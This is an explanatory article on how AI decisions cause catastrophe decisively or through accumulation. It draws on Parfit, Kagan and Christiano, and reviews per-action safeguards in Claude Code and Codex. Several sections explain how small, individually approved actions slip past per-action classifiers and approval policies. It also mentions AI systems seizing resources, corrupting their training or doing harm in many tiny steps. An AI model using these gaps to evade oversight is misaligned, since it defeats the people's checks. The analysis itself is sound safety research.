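# Decisive and Accumulative Catastrophe from AI Decisions

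## What makes a catastrophe decisive or accumulative

Research on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) studies how the decisions of AI systems could lead to very large losses, such as mass deaths, ruined infrastructure or the collapse of institutions. A decision here means any single choice of action, such as opening a valve, running a command, sending an email or answering a question. Two invented cases illustrate different routes to such a loss.

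An AI controller running a dam opens the floodgates all the way, and the water destroys the town below. Its log contains a single command without which nobody would have drowned. Elsewhere, a thousand AI controllers each irrigate one farm from the same aquifer, and each draws slightly too much water every day. After some years the wells run dry and the farms have to close, but no single command in the thousand logs emptied the aquifer.

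The flood is a *decisive catastrophe*, one that people can trace to a single identifiable decision or event. The dry wells are an *accumulative catastrophe*, one that results from many decisions, none of which would have caused it alone. The terms come from Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which applied them to human extinction and permanent collapse and contrasted them with the philosopher Toby Ord's view of catastrophe as "a single decisive event". They apply equally well to smaller disasters. The two kinds can also overlap. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that accumulated effects may contribute to a later catastrophe. For example, a dam whose controller has put off small repairs for ten years may burst after one badly timed release.

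The difference matters because many AI safeguards approve or block one action at a time. Such a safeguard could plausibly have prevented the floodgate catastrophe, but whether it could have saved the wells depends on what it tests for.

### Three criteria for a single decision

Judging decisions individually requires a rule for when a decision counts as catastrophic, called a *decision-level criterion*. Three kinds recur in the technical literature, and they classify the same decision differently more often than one might expect.

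The simplest is a threshold on loss: a decision counts as catastrophic if its expected cost exceeds some fixed amount. The hard part is choosing the amount. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, start from a robot that knocks over a vase, which makes things worse but is hardly a catastrophe, and conclude that a definition needs a scale. They build one from two reference points. The baseline value, B, is how well things go for the designer if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value, O, is the value of a course of events that has no relation to human preferences, roughly the world minus the benefits of past and continuing human effort. Performance V is then catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

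V ≤ B − η(B − O).

In the paper's toy example, a walk around a 48-by-48 grid, B is about 7.8 and O is 0. At η = 0.5, performance becomes catastrophic once it falls to 3.9, when the agent has undone half the baseline's advantage over a world indifferent to human wishes.

V, however, is the expected value of everything that follows from deploying the agent. The definition applies to a whole *trajectory*, the ordered sequence of a system's observations and actions, not to any single step. To apply a loss threshold to one decision, we must first work out its *marginal loss*, which is the difference the decision makes to the outcome, given what has happened before it and a stated assumption about what follows. The marginal loss depends on that assumption. For example, drawing water does little harm if the neighbours cut back tomorrow, but more if they carry on.

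Another criterion is whether the damage can be repaired, regardless of its size. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including serious medical errors and crashed robotic vehicles as well as society-scale disasters. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives the intuition that no amount of good driving afterwards makes up for a crash. Read literally, this criterion also makes it a catastrophe when the robot breaks the vase, if the vase was one of a kind.

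The last kind caps the probability of something going wrong. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), on agents that manage computer networks, gives a current example. Before an agent changes anything, the probability that the change violates a policy, or a condition the network must always satisfy, has to be at most ε, a small number fixed in advance. The formula does not include how much damage a violation would do.

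A decision that passes whichever criterion is in use is *individually benign*, even if it carries a small harm or a small risk. The label means little until somebody names the criterion. Take an alarm at 1,000 units of expected loss and a probability cap of 1 in 10,000:

- Pumping 10 units' worth of water out of an aquifer that never refills passes both tests and fails the test of repair.
- Shutting the pumps for a week, at a cost of 50,000 units that the farm earns back next season, trips the loss alarm and nothing else.
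- A manoeuvre with a 1-in-2,000 chance of losing 1,000,000 units has an expected loss of 500, so it stays under the alarm and breaks the cap.

A developer who reports that every action of an agent was harmless may have checked any one of these things.

### Four ways for benign decisions to add up

Environmental regulators have worked on this problem for decades. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Cumulative impact* (2010) required United States agencies to consider harm from "individually minor but collectively significant actions". The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the rule's deletion final in January 2026, on the ground that the council, a White House advisory body, lacks authority to bind other agencies. The analysis behind the rule doesn't depend on its legal status, and the best account of it is the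 council's *Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1997), a handbook for federal officials. It separates effects that simply add together from effects that interact. It also contains some evidence that people who review projects one at a time tend to miss both. Of 89 short environmental assessments that agencies announced in the first half of 1992, only 35 mentioned cumulative effects, and nearly half of those 35 offered no evidence for their conclusions.

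The handbook's example of plain addition is similar to the invented farms. Irrigation, household use and industrial cooling all draw down one aquifer. To see how far addition can go, suppose a catastrophe is a total loss of 1,000,000 units, an alarm sounds at any decision that causes a loss of 1,000 units or more, and each decision loses 10.

100,000 decisions × 10 units = 1,000,000 units

10 units ÷ 1,000 units = 1% of the alarm level

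The total reaches the catastrophic level without setting off the alarm, because each decision, including the last, draws only 10 units. In general, an alarm that sounds when a single decision reaches level a guarantees a total below L only if there are no more than L/a decisions. Here L is one million and a is 1,000, so the limit is 1,000 decisions, or one each for a thousand controllers. If each controller makes one 10-unit draw per day, the total reaches one million in 100 days.

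Lowering the alarm to 10 units would stop these draws, but it would also stop every other action that loses 10 units, many of them presumably worth the loss, and it would still miss a million decisions that lose 1 unit each. A *risk budget* works better because it keeps a running total. It limits total expected or possible loss and counts each action against that limit before the agent takes it. With a limit of 500,000 units, the controllers would have to stop after 50,000 draws. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) tests such a budget on fleets of agents.

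The sum also depends on how fast the system recovers. According to the Council on Environmental Quality, effects accumulate when a second disturbance arrives before the system has rebounded from the first. With the same individual draws, the thousand controllers do no lasting damage if rain restores 10,000 units a day, and they need 1,000 days instead of 100 if it restores 9,000.

When losses simply add up, each decision at least causes its own share of the total. The problem is worse where there is a *tipping point*, a level of accumulated change beyond which a large, irreversible loss follows. Suppose the aquifer lies on a coast. Pumping does no harm until the water falls below a certain level, when seawater enters and permanently ruins the aquifer. Almost every draw has a marginal loss near zero, but the one that crosses that level has a marginal loss equal to the whole aquifer, even though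 its controller did the same as the other 999. An evaluator who knew the level could flag that draw, but the Council on Environmental Quality concedes that finding such thresholds is often problematic.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes a different kind of tipping point. An AI system explains the architecture of some software, interprets logs and adapts existing code to a new environment. Each piece of help is permissible, and whoever reviews the last request has no particular reason to refuse it, but the combined help can remove the bottleneck that had made a harmful project infeasible.

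Risk can accumulate as well as harm. A decision with a tiny probability of disaster passes any reasonable cap, but an agent that keeps taking such decisions has to avoid disaster every time, and the probabilities of avoiding it multiply. Plaut and colleagues build their model of learning on this. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the learner tries to maximise the product of the payoffs. When the disaster comes, it comes through one decision that can be identified in the log, so it is decisive by the definitions above, even though the risk accumulated over many decisions. A cap on each decision still fails, because the fatal decision looked no different from the thousands that turned out fine.

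Finally, actions that are harmless on their own can cause harm together. *From Thinker to Society* (2026) gives the example of a banking agent that is allowed to read a customer's transaction records and to send email. Both actions are legitimate, but an agent that reads the records and then emails them to an outsider has leaked them. Counting actions doesn't help, because two are enough. The order also matters, since an email sent before the agent reads anything leaks nothing. Li and colleagues similarly point out that details a user shares with a chatbot for separate tasks can reveal more in combination, so accumulation is more than a count of small failures. To detect such combinations, a safeguard has to track what each action contained and where the contents went, which takes much more work than counting actions.

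### Cause, mistake and detection

After a catastrophe, people can easily confuse three questions: whether a given decision caused it, whether that decision was a mistake given the information available at the time, and whether a check could have caught the decision.

The usual test of causation is whether the outcome would have been different without the decision. Without the command to the floodgates, the town would have survived, but without any one controller's draws, the wells would still have run dry, perhaps a day or two later. By this test no controller caused the loss, though together they plainly did. Causes can be hard to find even with a single agent. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022), which covers agents that learn to avoid repeating accidents, notes that it is easy to label a crash as unsafe but hard to identify which action in which situation led to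 it. One option it mentions is to have human experts identify the cause, as they do for aviation accidents.

Whether a decision caused a catastrophe is separate from whether it was a mistake. If a faulty sensor had reported that the dam was about to overflow, opening the gates would have been a reasonable decision, even though it would still have caused the flood. A controller that opens the gates for no reason when the reservoir is nearly empty has made a mistake that harms no one. For the farms, the judgment depends on what information each controller had about the others. Its draw was defensible if it had none, but reckless if it had the regional figures.

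Whether a check detects a catastrophe depends largely on when the check happens. *Trial without Error* (2017), a study of AI agents learning Atari games under human supervision, calls some catastrophes "locally avoidable", meaning that a change of course just beforehand prevents them. In the tennis-like game Pong, a paddle about to enter a forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen can move up. A last-moment move often can't prevent the loss of a point, because the critical error came hundreds of frames earlier. A check on the final action can therefore miss a catastrophe that has one clear cause. A catastrophe with no single cause can still be detected early. No single draw in the thousand logs would fail a check, but one meter in the aquifer would have shown the trouble years ahead.

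### What a per-action safeguard does

An AI agent works in a loop. The underlying model receives a task and proposes an action, typically a *tool call*, which is a request to run a command, edit a file or contact a website. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one. A *per-action safeguard* approves or blocks each proposed action separately before it is carried out. It may be a permission prompt, which lets a person decide, or a tool-call filter, which checks the action against fixed rules or has a second model judge it. For systems that mainly produce text, the counterpart is an output classifier, a model that checks each reply for forbidden content before the user receives it.

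Claude Code, the programming agent of the AI company Anthropic, has both prompts and filters. In manual mode, according to Anthropic's documentation, it stops and asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, now the usual starting mode, a classifier model reviews actions instead. Every action goes through a fixed order of steps, with some exceptions at each:

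1. If the user has written a rule that allows or forbids the action, or requires a prompt for it, that rule settles the matter.
2. Read-only actions, and edits to files in the working folder, go ahead automatically.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can look for another way.

By default, the classifier blocks many actions, including mass deletion of cloud storage, sending sensitive data to outside addresses, and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. These actions are blocked in large part because the damage they cause is hard to repair.

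Prompts are a weak check. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. In a study Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and, partway through, met one prompt that showed a clearly dangerous command. They caught it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The study is strong evidence about decisive errors, because each session contained one conspicuous danger, but it provides no evidence about a hundred commands that are each slightly unwise.

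Auto mode's classifier considers more than each action in isolation. It receives the user's messages and earlier tool calls, except read-only lookups, and it reviews a helper agent's finished work on a delegated task before the main agent reads the report. Auto mode also counts blocked actions, and after 3 in a row or 20 in a session, it pauses and the prompts return. Allowed actions don't add to this count, however many there are.

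Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, relies more on containment. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses the agent can reach, and an approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask. Users can have a reviewer agent answer those requests. The reviewer can allow low-risk and medium-risk actions, denies critical-risk ones, and allows high-risk ones only if the user has given enough authorisation and no rule forbids them. Actions that stay inside the sandbox get no extra review. OpenAI says that in its own use of Codex, everyday low-risk actions should be frictionless and higher-risk ones should stop for review.

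The sandbox offers some protection against accumulation because its limits hold however many actions the agent takes. Even a million edits inside the workspace change nothing outside it. The approval policy sets the level of scrutiny by the risk of each single action. This is a sensible way to catch a command to open the floodgates, but it can miss harm that accumulates. If the thousand irrigation controllers were under the same policy, each with its own reviewer, every reviewer could rate every draw of water as low-risk until the wells failed.

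## Parfit's Harmless Torturers: can a single act register a shared harm?

A reviewer who approves each draw of water because it changes almost nothing relies on an argument that moral philosophers have disputed for decades. Derek Parfit attacked it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a chapter on five "mistakes in moral mathematics" that contains one of the debate's standard cases.

Parfit imagines a thousand torturers and a thousand victims, and the victims start each day in mild pain. In what he calls the Bad Old Days, each torturer turns a switch a thousand times on one victim's machine. The victim cannot feel the difference any single turn makes, but the thousand turns together leave him in severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on every victim's machine. The victims suffer the same severe pain, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly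 worse. Parfit calls these men the Harmless Torturers and argues that each acts just as wrongly as he did before.

Suppose each turn adds 1 unit of pain. A torturer inflicts 1,000 units on one person under the old routine and 1 unit on each of 1,000 people under the new one. His total contribution is the same, but the most he inflicts on any one person has fallen from 1,000 units to 1.

### Sets of acts, and effects nobody can feel

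Two of the five mistakes Parfit identifies would excuse the torturers. One is to assume that if an act is wrong because of its effects, only the effects of that act matter. In his counterexample, two gunmen shoot the same man, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Parfit counts an act as harming someone only if that person would have been better off had the agent acted differently, which is close to the marginal loss defined earlier. By that measure neither gunman harms the victim, because he would have died anyway. Each shot has a marginal loss of zero, even though the two shots together kill him.

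The other mistake is to think that effects on people can't make an act wrong if those people could never notice them. If no turn of the switch made the pain worse, the pain after one turn would be no worse than before it, the pain after two turns would be no worse than after one, and so on, until the severe pain after a thousand turns was no worse than the mild pain at the start. This mistake is more tempting than the first because it seems odd to speak of pain that nobody feels.

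Parfit thinks pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. The other possibility he sees is that "no worse than" is not transitive, in which case a thousand acts can each make the pain no worse and still make it much worse together. On either view, the fact that nobody could notice an act's effect doesn't excuse it.

Parfit's solution is that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong if it belongs to a group of acts that together cause harm. One of his conditions for cases like the torturers is that each member of the group must know how the harm comes about and believe that enough of the others will act.

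Adding up the thousand small effects of each torturer's act would also condemn him. Parfit prefers to appeal to the group because of a further case, the Single Torturer. One morning only one man turns up for work, and the victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes, about as much as five hundred turns would produce. He presses the button once. This has the same effect as the five hundred and first turn on an ordinary day, except that no group is torturing anyone. Parfit is inclined to think the man acts wrongly, but he knows many people who disagree and wants a principle that they can accept too.

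Deciding who belongs to the group is hard. In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Julia Nefsky asks why a torturer can't reply that his act made no difference and so isn't part of the set of acts that did. Parfit had proposed that the responsible group is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. This excludes bystanders (his example is Fred Astaire), but he saw that some cases have no single smallest group. If a rescue needs four people and five take part, any four of them would have been enough. According to Nefsky, Parfit admitted in 1986 that his detailed principles exclude the acts he wanted them to include.

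Shared intention might define the group instead. Nefsky discusses Christopher Kutz's proposal that people act together when each intends to do their part in a common project, such as building a sandcastle. The torturers plausibly meet this condition. Drivers who together damage the climate don't, as Kutz recognises, and neither do farmers who happen to share an aquifer.

### Kagan's expected share

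In *Do I Make a Difference?*, the philosopher Shelly Kagan (2011) argues that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can condemn such acts one at a time. He thinks shared harms come in steps. Most acts trigger no step, but each has some chance of triggering one, and the step is large enough to make up for the small chance.

His main example is buying a factory-farmed chicken, on the assumption that the bird suffers more than the buyer enjoys the meal. The butcher doesn't react to each sale. He orders another crate of 25 whenever 25 chickens have gone, so a customer who knows nothing about the day's sales faces this calculation:

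1/25 chance of triggering an order × 25 chickens = 1 chicken expected

The size of the crate doesn't change the expected effect of one sale. If every T-th sale triggers an order for T chickens, the expected effect of each sale is one chicken. More generally, if n acts together cause a harm B and each is equally likely to trigger it, each has an expected harm of B/n. If the acts also produce a total benefit g, spread evenly among them, each has a net expected value of (g − B)/n, which is negative whenever the acts together do more harm than good.

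Kagan points out that the 1/25 is the chance that the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, not the chance of being the customer who buys the 25th chicken. If that customer had walked past, the next one would have triggered the order. Suppose exactly 75 people buy a chicken. The butcher orders three crates, but he would have ordered two if any one of them had stayed away, so each purchase made a difference of 25 chickens. If 67 people buy, he orders two crates and would still have ordered two if any one of them had stayed away, so nobody made a difference, including the 50th customer. Someone with perfect records of the day would therefore find either that every customer made a difference or that none did.

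The expected share of one chicken therefore depends on the customer not knowing how many others will buy. Kagan accepts that a customer who knows that exactly 66 others will buy has no effect on the order and doesn't act wrongly by consequentialist standards. Kagan's method also differs from dividing the harm equally among everyone involved, which Parfit lists as another mistake. In Parfit's example, four people are enough to save a hundred trapped miners. A fifth who joins them could claim an equal share of 20 lives, although he has saved nobody and has left ten other people to die elsewhere.

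The torturers are a harder case for Kagan because no single turn of the switch seems to affect the victim's pain. He replies that the case can't be as described. If the victim were asked at every setting whether he is in pain, he would say no at the bottom and yes at the top, so his answer has to change somewhere between neighbouring settings. The change might be very slight. He might report mild discomfort 11 times out of 100 instead of 10, or notice the difference only by comparing both settings with no current at all. Kagan still counts that as a difference in how the victim feels, so he concludes that some turns of the switch do hurt.

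### Harms without a sharp step

Nefsky doubts that every shared harm has such a trigger. The blog post *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) includes her example of a village that takes so many fish that the stock can no longer recover. There may be "no precise triggering point" between a healthy stock and a failing one. If no particular fish can make the difference, Kagan has no triggering event to assign a probability to.

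The post replies that a missing boundary may just mean the harm is graded. Whether many of the catches each weaken the stock a little or a few weaken it a lot, the expected effect of one catch is about the same. This is convincing for fish, since a population can be more or less able to recover. It is less obviously right for pain, where the original puzzle was whether a difference too small to feel is a difference at all. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, uses theories of vagueness to look for an answer. He thinks Nefsky exposed serious gaps in Kagan's argument but hasn't shown that its conclusion is wrong.

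Another of Nefsky's objections accepts Kagan's claim that each act has an expected harm. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) describes a version of the torture case with only one victim, in which each torturer's expected harm is tiny. Suppose each torturer also gets a noticeable benefit from turning the switch. If his share of the harm is 1 unit and his benefit is 2, he should turn the switch according to the expected-value calculation. But if a thousand torturers act on that calculation, the victim ends up in agony.

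*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) argues that a collective harm counts against a moral theory only when the people who cause it are successfully following that theory. These torturers do follow the calculation correctly, but its defenders can reply that a trade worth making once is worth making a thousand times. In total, the torturers gain 2,000 units of welfare and the victim loses 1,000. Whether that justifies what they do depends on whether many small pleasures can outweigh one person's agony, which many people deny. Any fault then lies in how welfare is added up, and judging all thousand acts together by the same sum would give the same result.

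### Buffers and waste

In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) accepts for the sake of argument that there are thresholds, but disputes the probability that a single act crosses one. His example is Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month. He has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000, and his neighbour burns the rest. If Richard ever sells more than 18,000, he will print 25,000 the next month. On reasoning like Kagan's, each buyer would have a 1-in-5,000 chance of causing 5,000 extra shirts, so the expected effect would be one extra shirt. But a buyer who knows Richard's history knows that sales will almost certainly stay well below 18,000. If the chance of being the decisive buyer is, say, one in a billion, the expected effect is 0.000005 of a shirt.

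Budolfson argues that real supply chains work in a similar way. Shops throw meat out or sell it for dog food, and ranchers decide how many cattle to raise mainly by their land, their budget and the price of feed. These buffers can be smaller than Richard's and one customer's signal will still almost certainly get lost, because there are reliably buffers at every stage. He thinks the mistake is to put 1/n in the formula instead of the actual probability of triggering the effect. He also notes an unpleasant consequence of judging each purchase on its own, which is that farmers could make every purchase innocent by raising even more animals and wasting them.

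Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, concede that Kagan's rule doesn't hold in general, but defend something close to it for ordinary chicken purchases. They start from a published estimate that buying a million extra chickens across the United States leads to about 760,000 extra chickens being raised. That total is the sum of the expected effects of the first extra purchase, the second and so on, so the average expected effect is 0.76 chickens per purchase. Spread over a week, a million purchases come to fewer than three per supermarket. It would be strange if one purchase had almost no expected effect while a few more at the same shop, or others at shops thousands of miles away, had a large one.

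Their second argument allows production to respond to demand in jumps, with wide buffers in between. A buyer doesn't know where total demand lies between the jumps, so the expected effect of one purchase is an average over many possible totals. Suppose the buyer's best guess is 9.6 billion chickens a year, with a standard deviation of 10 million. The chance that the true total falls within any particular range of one million is then at most about 4%, and Isaacs and colleagues derive a lower bound for the expected effect of one purchase:

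0.76 − 2 × 0.04 = 0.68 chickens

The factor of 2 comes from the assumption that a million purchases raise production by at most two million. The argument does not apply to Richard's customers because their uncertainty about his sales is very small compared with how far those sales are from the trigger.

Isaacs and colleagues also answer the objection about lost signals. If shops sent their orders by carrier pigeon and wholesalers passed them on by skywriting, and each method worked one time in ten, only 1% of orders would reach the farm. One purchase would then have a hundredth of the effect it would otherwise have. But the effect of a million purchases would shrink by the same factor, and the market data show that large changes in demand do get through. Norcross, whose version of the argument Budolfson also criticises, replied in 2020 that even significantly different figures could justify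 giving up meat.

The argument from total demand is strong for large markets, because the expected effect can't be close to zero for every purchase if it is substantial for a million purchases together. Budolfson's result still holds where someone knows that a trigger is far away and that the buffer will renew itself, as it does when Richard prints a fresh stock every month. But each draw from an aquifer that doesn't refill uses up some of the margin that made the earlier draws look safe.

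### From expected shares to thresholds

A judge can detect some shared harms in a single act by adding up its effects on everyone. Parfit imagines a commuter who drives instead of taking the bus and delays a thousand people by two seconds each. Each delay is too small to complain about, but together they total over 33 minutes, probably more than the driver saved.

This works because the comparison is between the driver's small gain and the small loss he causes. Likewise, in Kagan's test, B/n and g/n shrink together as the number of people grows, so the verdict stays the same. A fixed alarm threshold doesn't shrink, so even if Kagan is exactly right, enough contributors will bring each one's expected share below it, as happened with the draws of water. The dispute over whether the expected harm of a purchase is 1 chicken or 0.68 matters little here, since both figures are far below any level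 that people would call catastrophic.

A cap on probability works less well as the steps get larger. When orders go out in crates of 25 chickens, a purchase has a 1-in-25 chance of triggering an order, and a cap of 1 in 10,000 would block it. If the farm instead adjusts its output in blocks of 250,000, the chance is 1 in 250,000 and the cap allows the purchase, although the expected harm is still one chicken.

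Parfit treats ignoring small chances as a mistake in its own right. His example is nuclear engineers who disregard any risk of one in a million or less. Suppose there are 1,000 reactors, each with 1,000 components, and each component has a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing catastrophically. The engineers would run that risk a million times a day, and the chance of at least one catastrophe on the first day would be about 63%.

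Better estimates for single acts would help, but they require information from beyond the act. Isaacs and colleagues got their 0.68 from data on the whole market, and nobody could have worked it out by watching one customer. Parfit's repair requires still more information: what the others are doing, whether enough of them will do it, and what the agent knows about this. A record of one button press contains none of that. The Single Torturer and the five hundred and first of the Harmless Torturers press the same button with the same effect, so anyone who thinks that only one of them acts wrongly has to distinguish them by something other than the act.

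## Christiano's two definitions: catastrophic decisions and low-stakes decisions

People who train AI systems also have to decide whether to judge single acts or a whole record of conduct. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend), has defined a training goal for each. In *Learning with Catastrophes* (2016), a system fails if it makes even one catastrophic decision. In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), any small number of decisions has little effect, and the system has to do well in the long run. Christiano thinks these two problems together make up roughly all of alignment, so harm that accumulates from small decisions should fall under one of them.

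### Failure at the first catastrophic transcript

The 2016 definition starts from events so bad that people won't accept them even once. Christiano's example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. Ordinary machine learning can't reliably avoid such events without strong assumptions about the data.

In his model, an agent works through a series of episodes. Each episode produces a *transcript*, which records what the agent observed and did, and earns a reward between 0 and 1. An oracle, for example a human quality analyst, can read any transcript and judge whether it is catastrophic. It should mark a transcript only if both of these are true:

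- The agent made a catastrophically bad decision.
- The agent's observations were plausible, so its designers had a right to expect it to handle them.

During training, the developers can show the oracle any transcript, including ones they made up. The agent can't consult the oracle while acting, because nobody has time to review each move. (The learners that Plaut and colleagues study can ask a mentor for help during a task.) If a real episode produces a marked transcript, the system has failed. A training method therefore gets two scores, the probability of such a failure and the total reward if none occurs.

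With unlimited access to the oracle, a simple procedure would work. Before each episode, the developers run the agent in every possible environment. Whenever a run produces a marked transcript, they add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and start again. If the agent learns competently, the search eventually turns up no more marked transcripts. But no computer could search every environment, so Christiano suggests training a second AI system to look for situations where the agent makes a catastrophic decision. He also doubts that a human could serve as the oracle for a powerful system, whose catastrophic actions might look inoffensive. The oracle would need to be a team of humans and AI systems more competent than the system in training.

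None of this would have kept the wells from running dry. Suppose an episode is one day on one farm. The transcript shows a controller that reads its sensors, draws slightly too much water and switches off, which contains nothing for the oracle to mark. Even the exhaustive search would find nothing, because none of the thousand controllers makes a catastrophically bad decision on any day.

Longer episodes only partly help. If one episode covers the whole region for ten years, the transcript ends with dry wells, but the oracle still has to find a catastrophically bad decision in it. It could perhaps treat the entire pumping policy as one decision, but it has to find fault with something the agent did, not just with the outcome. A commenter on the post gave the reason. Christiano assumes that some way of behaving avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. If the environment could do anything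 and the oracle looked only at outcomes, some environment would produce the bad outcome however the agent behaved, and every agent would fail.

A set of personal notes on the two definitions, *low vs high stakes alignment*, puts harm from many small steps outside the catastrophe setting. Such harm could show up only in the reward. If overpumping lowered the reward by 0.001 per episode, a million episodes would lose 1,000 units, as much as a thousand episodes with no reward at all. But the reward can reflect the damage only if whoever assigns it knows about the damage.

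### When no small number of decisions matters

In the 2021 post, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and care instead about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. This rules out settings where AI systems could quickly seize resources or corrupt their own training. If they try something slower, developers can keep retraining them until their behaviour changes, before anything irreversible happens.

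A system that has learned from past inputs may behave badly when the inputs change. In a low-stakes setting, this does little harm, because the developers can let the system behave badly for a while and retrain it on the new inputs. Assuming low stakes therefore lets researchers set this problem aside and focus on finding an objective that rewards the behaviour people want.

The formal version has four quantities:

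- T is the number of decisions.
- U[t](y) is the expected utility if the system gives output y at step t and then acts well at every later step.
- ρ is a bound on the difference in U[t] between any two outputs, so no single decision can cost more than ρ.
- k is the retraining delay. Developers can train the system on everything up to step t before it has to act at step t + k.

The goal is for total utility to be within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned system would achieve, where the O means that constant factors don't count. With ρ = 1 and k = 10, and ignoring the constants, the permitted shortfall is:

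T = 10,000: 1 × 10 × 100 = 1,000

T = 1,000,000: 1 × 10 × 1,000 = 10,000

When the number of decisions rises a hundredfold, from ten thousand to a million, the permitted total loss rises only tenfold, so the permitted average per decision falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The worst possible system would lose 1 unit on every decision, so these averages are 10% and 1% of the worst case. For fewer than 100 decisions, the permitted total is more than the worst case, so the goal doesn't constrain the system.

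Whether the shortfall is tolerable depends on what else is at stake. A loss of 10,000 units may be trivial compared with the benefits of a million useful decisions. But if the losses all come from a single aquifer worth 5,000 units, a system can use up the aquifer while still meeting the goal. A falling average is reassuring only when the total value at stake grows with the number of decisions.

The √T comes from *online learning*, the study of learners that make a decision, see the result and adjust before the next one. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), a textbook, measures such a learner by its *regret*, the difference between its total cost and the cost of the best fixed decision in hindsight. One of its algorithms shows why regret can grow so slowly. A learner has N experts, each with a weight. It follows one at random, favouring those with more weight, and after each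 round it cuts the weight of every expert who was wrong by a fraction ε. If the best expert makes L mistakes, the learner can expect to make at most

(1 + ε)L + (log N)/ε

A large ε makes the learner overreact to a good expert's occasional mistakes, and a small one makes it slow to abandon bad experts. The best choice of ε limits the extra mistakes to 2√(L log N). With ten experts, that is about 96 if the best expert makes 1,000 mistakes, and about 960 if the best expert makes 100,000.

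Christiano's goal is fairly loose about delay. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) builds on a 2002 result for convex losses, which are bowl-shaped and so have no misleading low points. For these losses, the best achievable regret with a fixed delay d grows as √(T(d + 1)). Christiano's k = 10 corresponds to d = 9, which gives about 316 for ten thousand decisions, compared with 1,000 under his goal. The losses of neural networks are not convex, and Christiano concedes that the proof doesn't cover them. He expects something similar to hold in practice, partly because any difficulty finding the best settings would hold back the aligned system as well.

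### A thousand tiny pieces

Christiano thinks a low-stakes situation can still be unsafe. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change must happen in small steps over thousands of days. AI systems could still do enormous damage there if people couldn't understand what the systems were doing, and things could get worse "in a thousand tiny pieces". In his terms, ρ limits the size of each piece, but whether the pieces add up to damage depends on what the training rewards.

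Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, raised the same danger in a comment under the post. He wrote that bureaucracy could make every single decision low-stakes, but an AI system could still cause a lot of trouble if nobody in the bureaucracy understood what it was doing. He doubted that low stakes made an especially clean subproblem, and asked why one shouldn't simply assume that the system is trying to optimise the true reward function.

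Christiano replied that this assumption is hard to pin down. A reward function that comes from examples may extend to new situations in several reasonable ways, and it isn't clear which of them a system would have to pursue to count as "trying". He preferred to assume something about the world, that some real problems have low stakes. Researchers can't then use the assumption to excuse a training method that creates high stakes of its own. Shah came to agree and rewrote his opinion to say that the definition is cleaner because its assumption is about the environment, which researchers take as given, instead of the AI system they are trying to produce. Christiano admitted that some room for cheating remains, because the utilities in his definition depend on the training procedure.

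If stakes are a property of the environment, nobody can judge them from the action alone. For example, drawing 10 units of water is a low-stakes decision when the aquifer is full, but not when seawater is just below the pump.

### Marginal losses sum exactly

Christiano's utilities also make it possible to work out how much each decision contributes to an accumulated loss. Let V[t] be the value of acting well from step t onwards, given everything that has happened so far. Acting well starts with the best available output, so V[t] = U[t](best). Once the system has chosen an output, the value of acting well from the next step is V[t+1] = U[t](chosen). The marginal loss of decision t is therefore

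U[t](best) − U[t](chosen) = V[t] − V[t+1]

Adding these up over all T decisions cancels every value in between:

(V[1] − V[2]) + (V[2] − V[3]) + … + (V[T] − V[T+1]) = V[1] − V[T+1]

V[1] is what good conduct throughout would have achieved, and V[T+1] is what the system actually achieved. The marginal losses sum to exactly the total shortfall. If chance affects the results, the equation holds on average.

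Christiano uses this sum to argue that a perfect objective and continual retraining would be enough in a low-stakes setting. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where systems learn from rewards, call a general version of the sum the performance difference lemma. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) cites a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford as one of the first statements of the lemma.

Exact accounting therefore captures all of the accumulated loss. For the thousand controllers, a running total of the marginal losses comes to the full million units, but an alarm that tests each loss separately never goes off, because each loss is below the threshold.

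The sum is exact only because we calculate each marginal loss as if all later conduct will be good. Parfit's two gunmen each had a marginal loss of zero because we took the other man's shot as given. If one man instead fires slightly earlier, and we judge each shot as if nobody will fire after it, the earlier shot causes a loss of one life and the later shot adds nothing, so the total is one life, as it should be. But these marginal losses are a poor guide to blame, since few people would say that the second gunman did nothing wrong.

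### Harm that the objective omits

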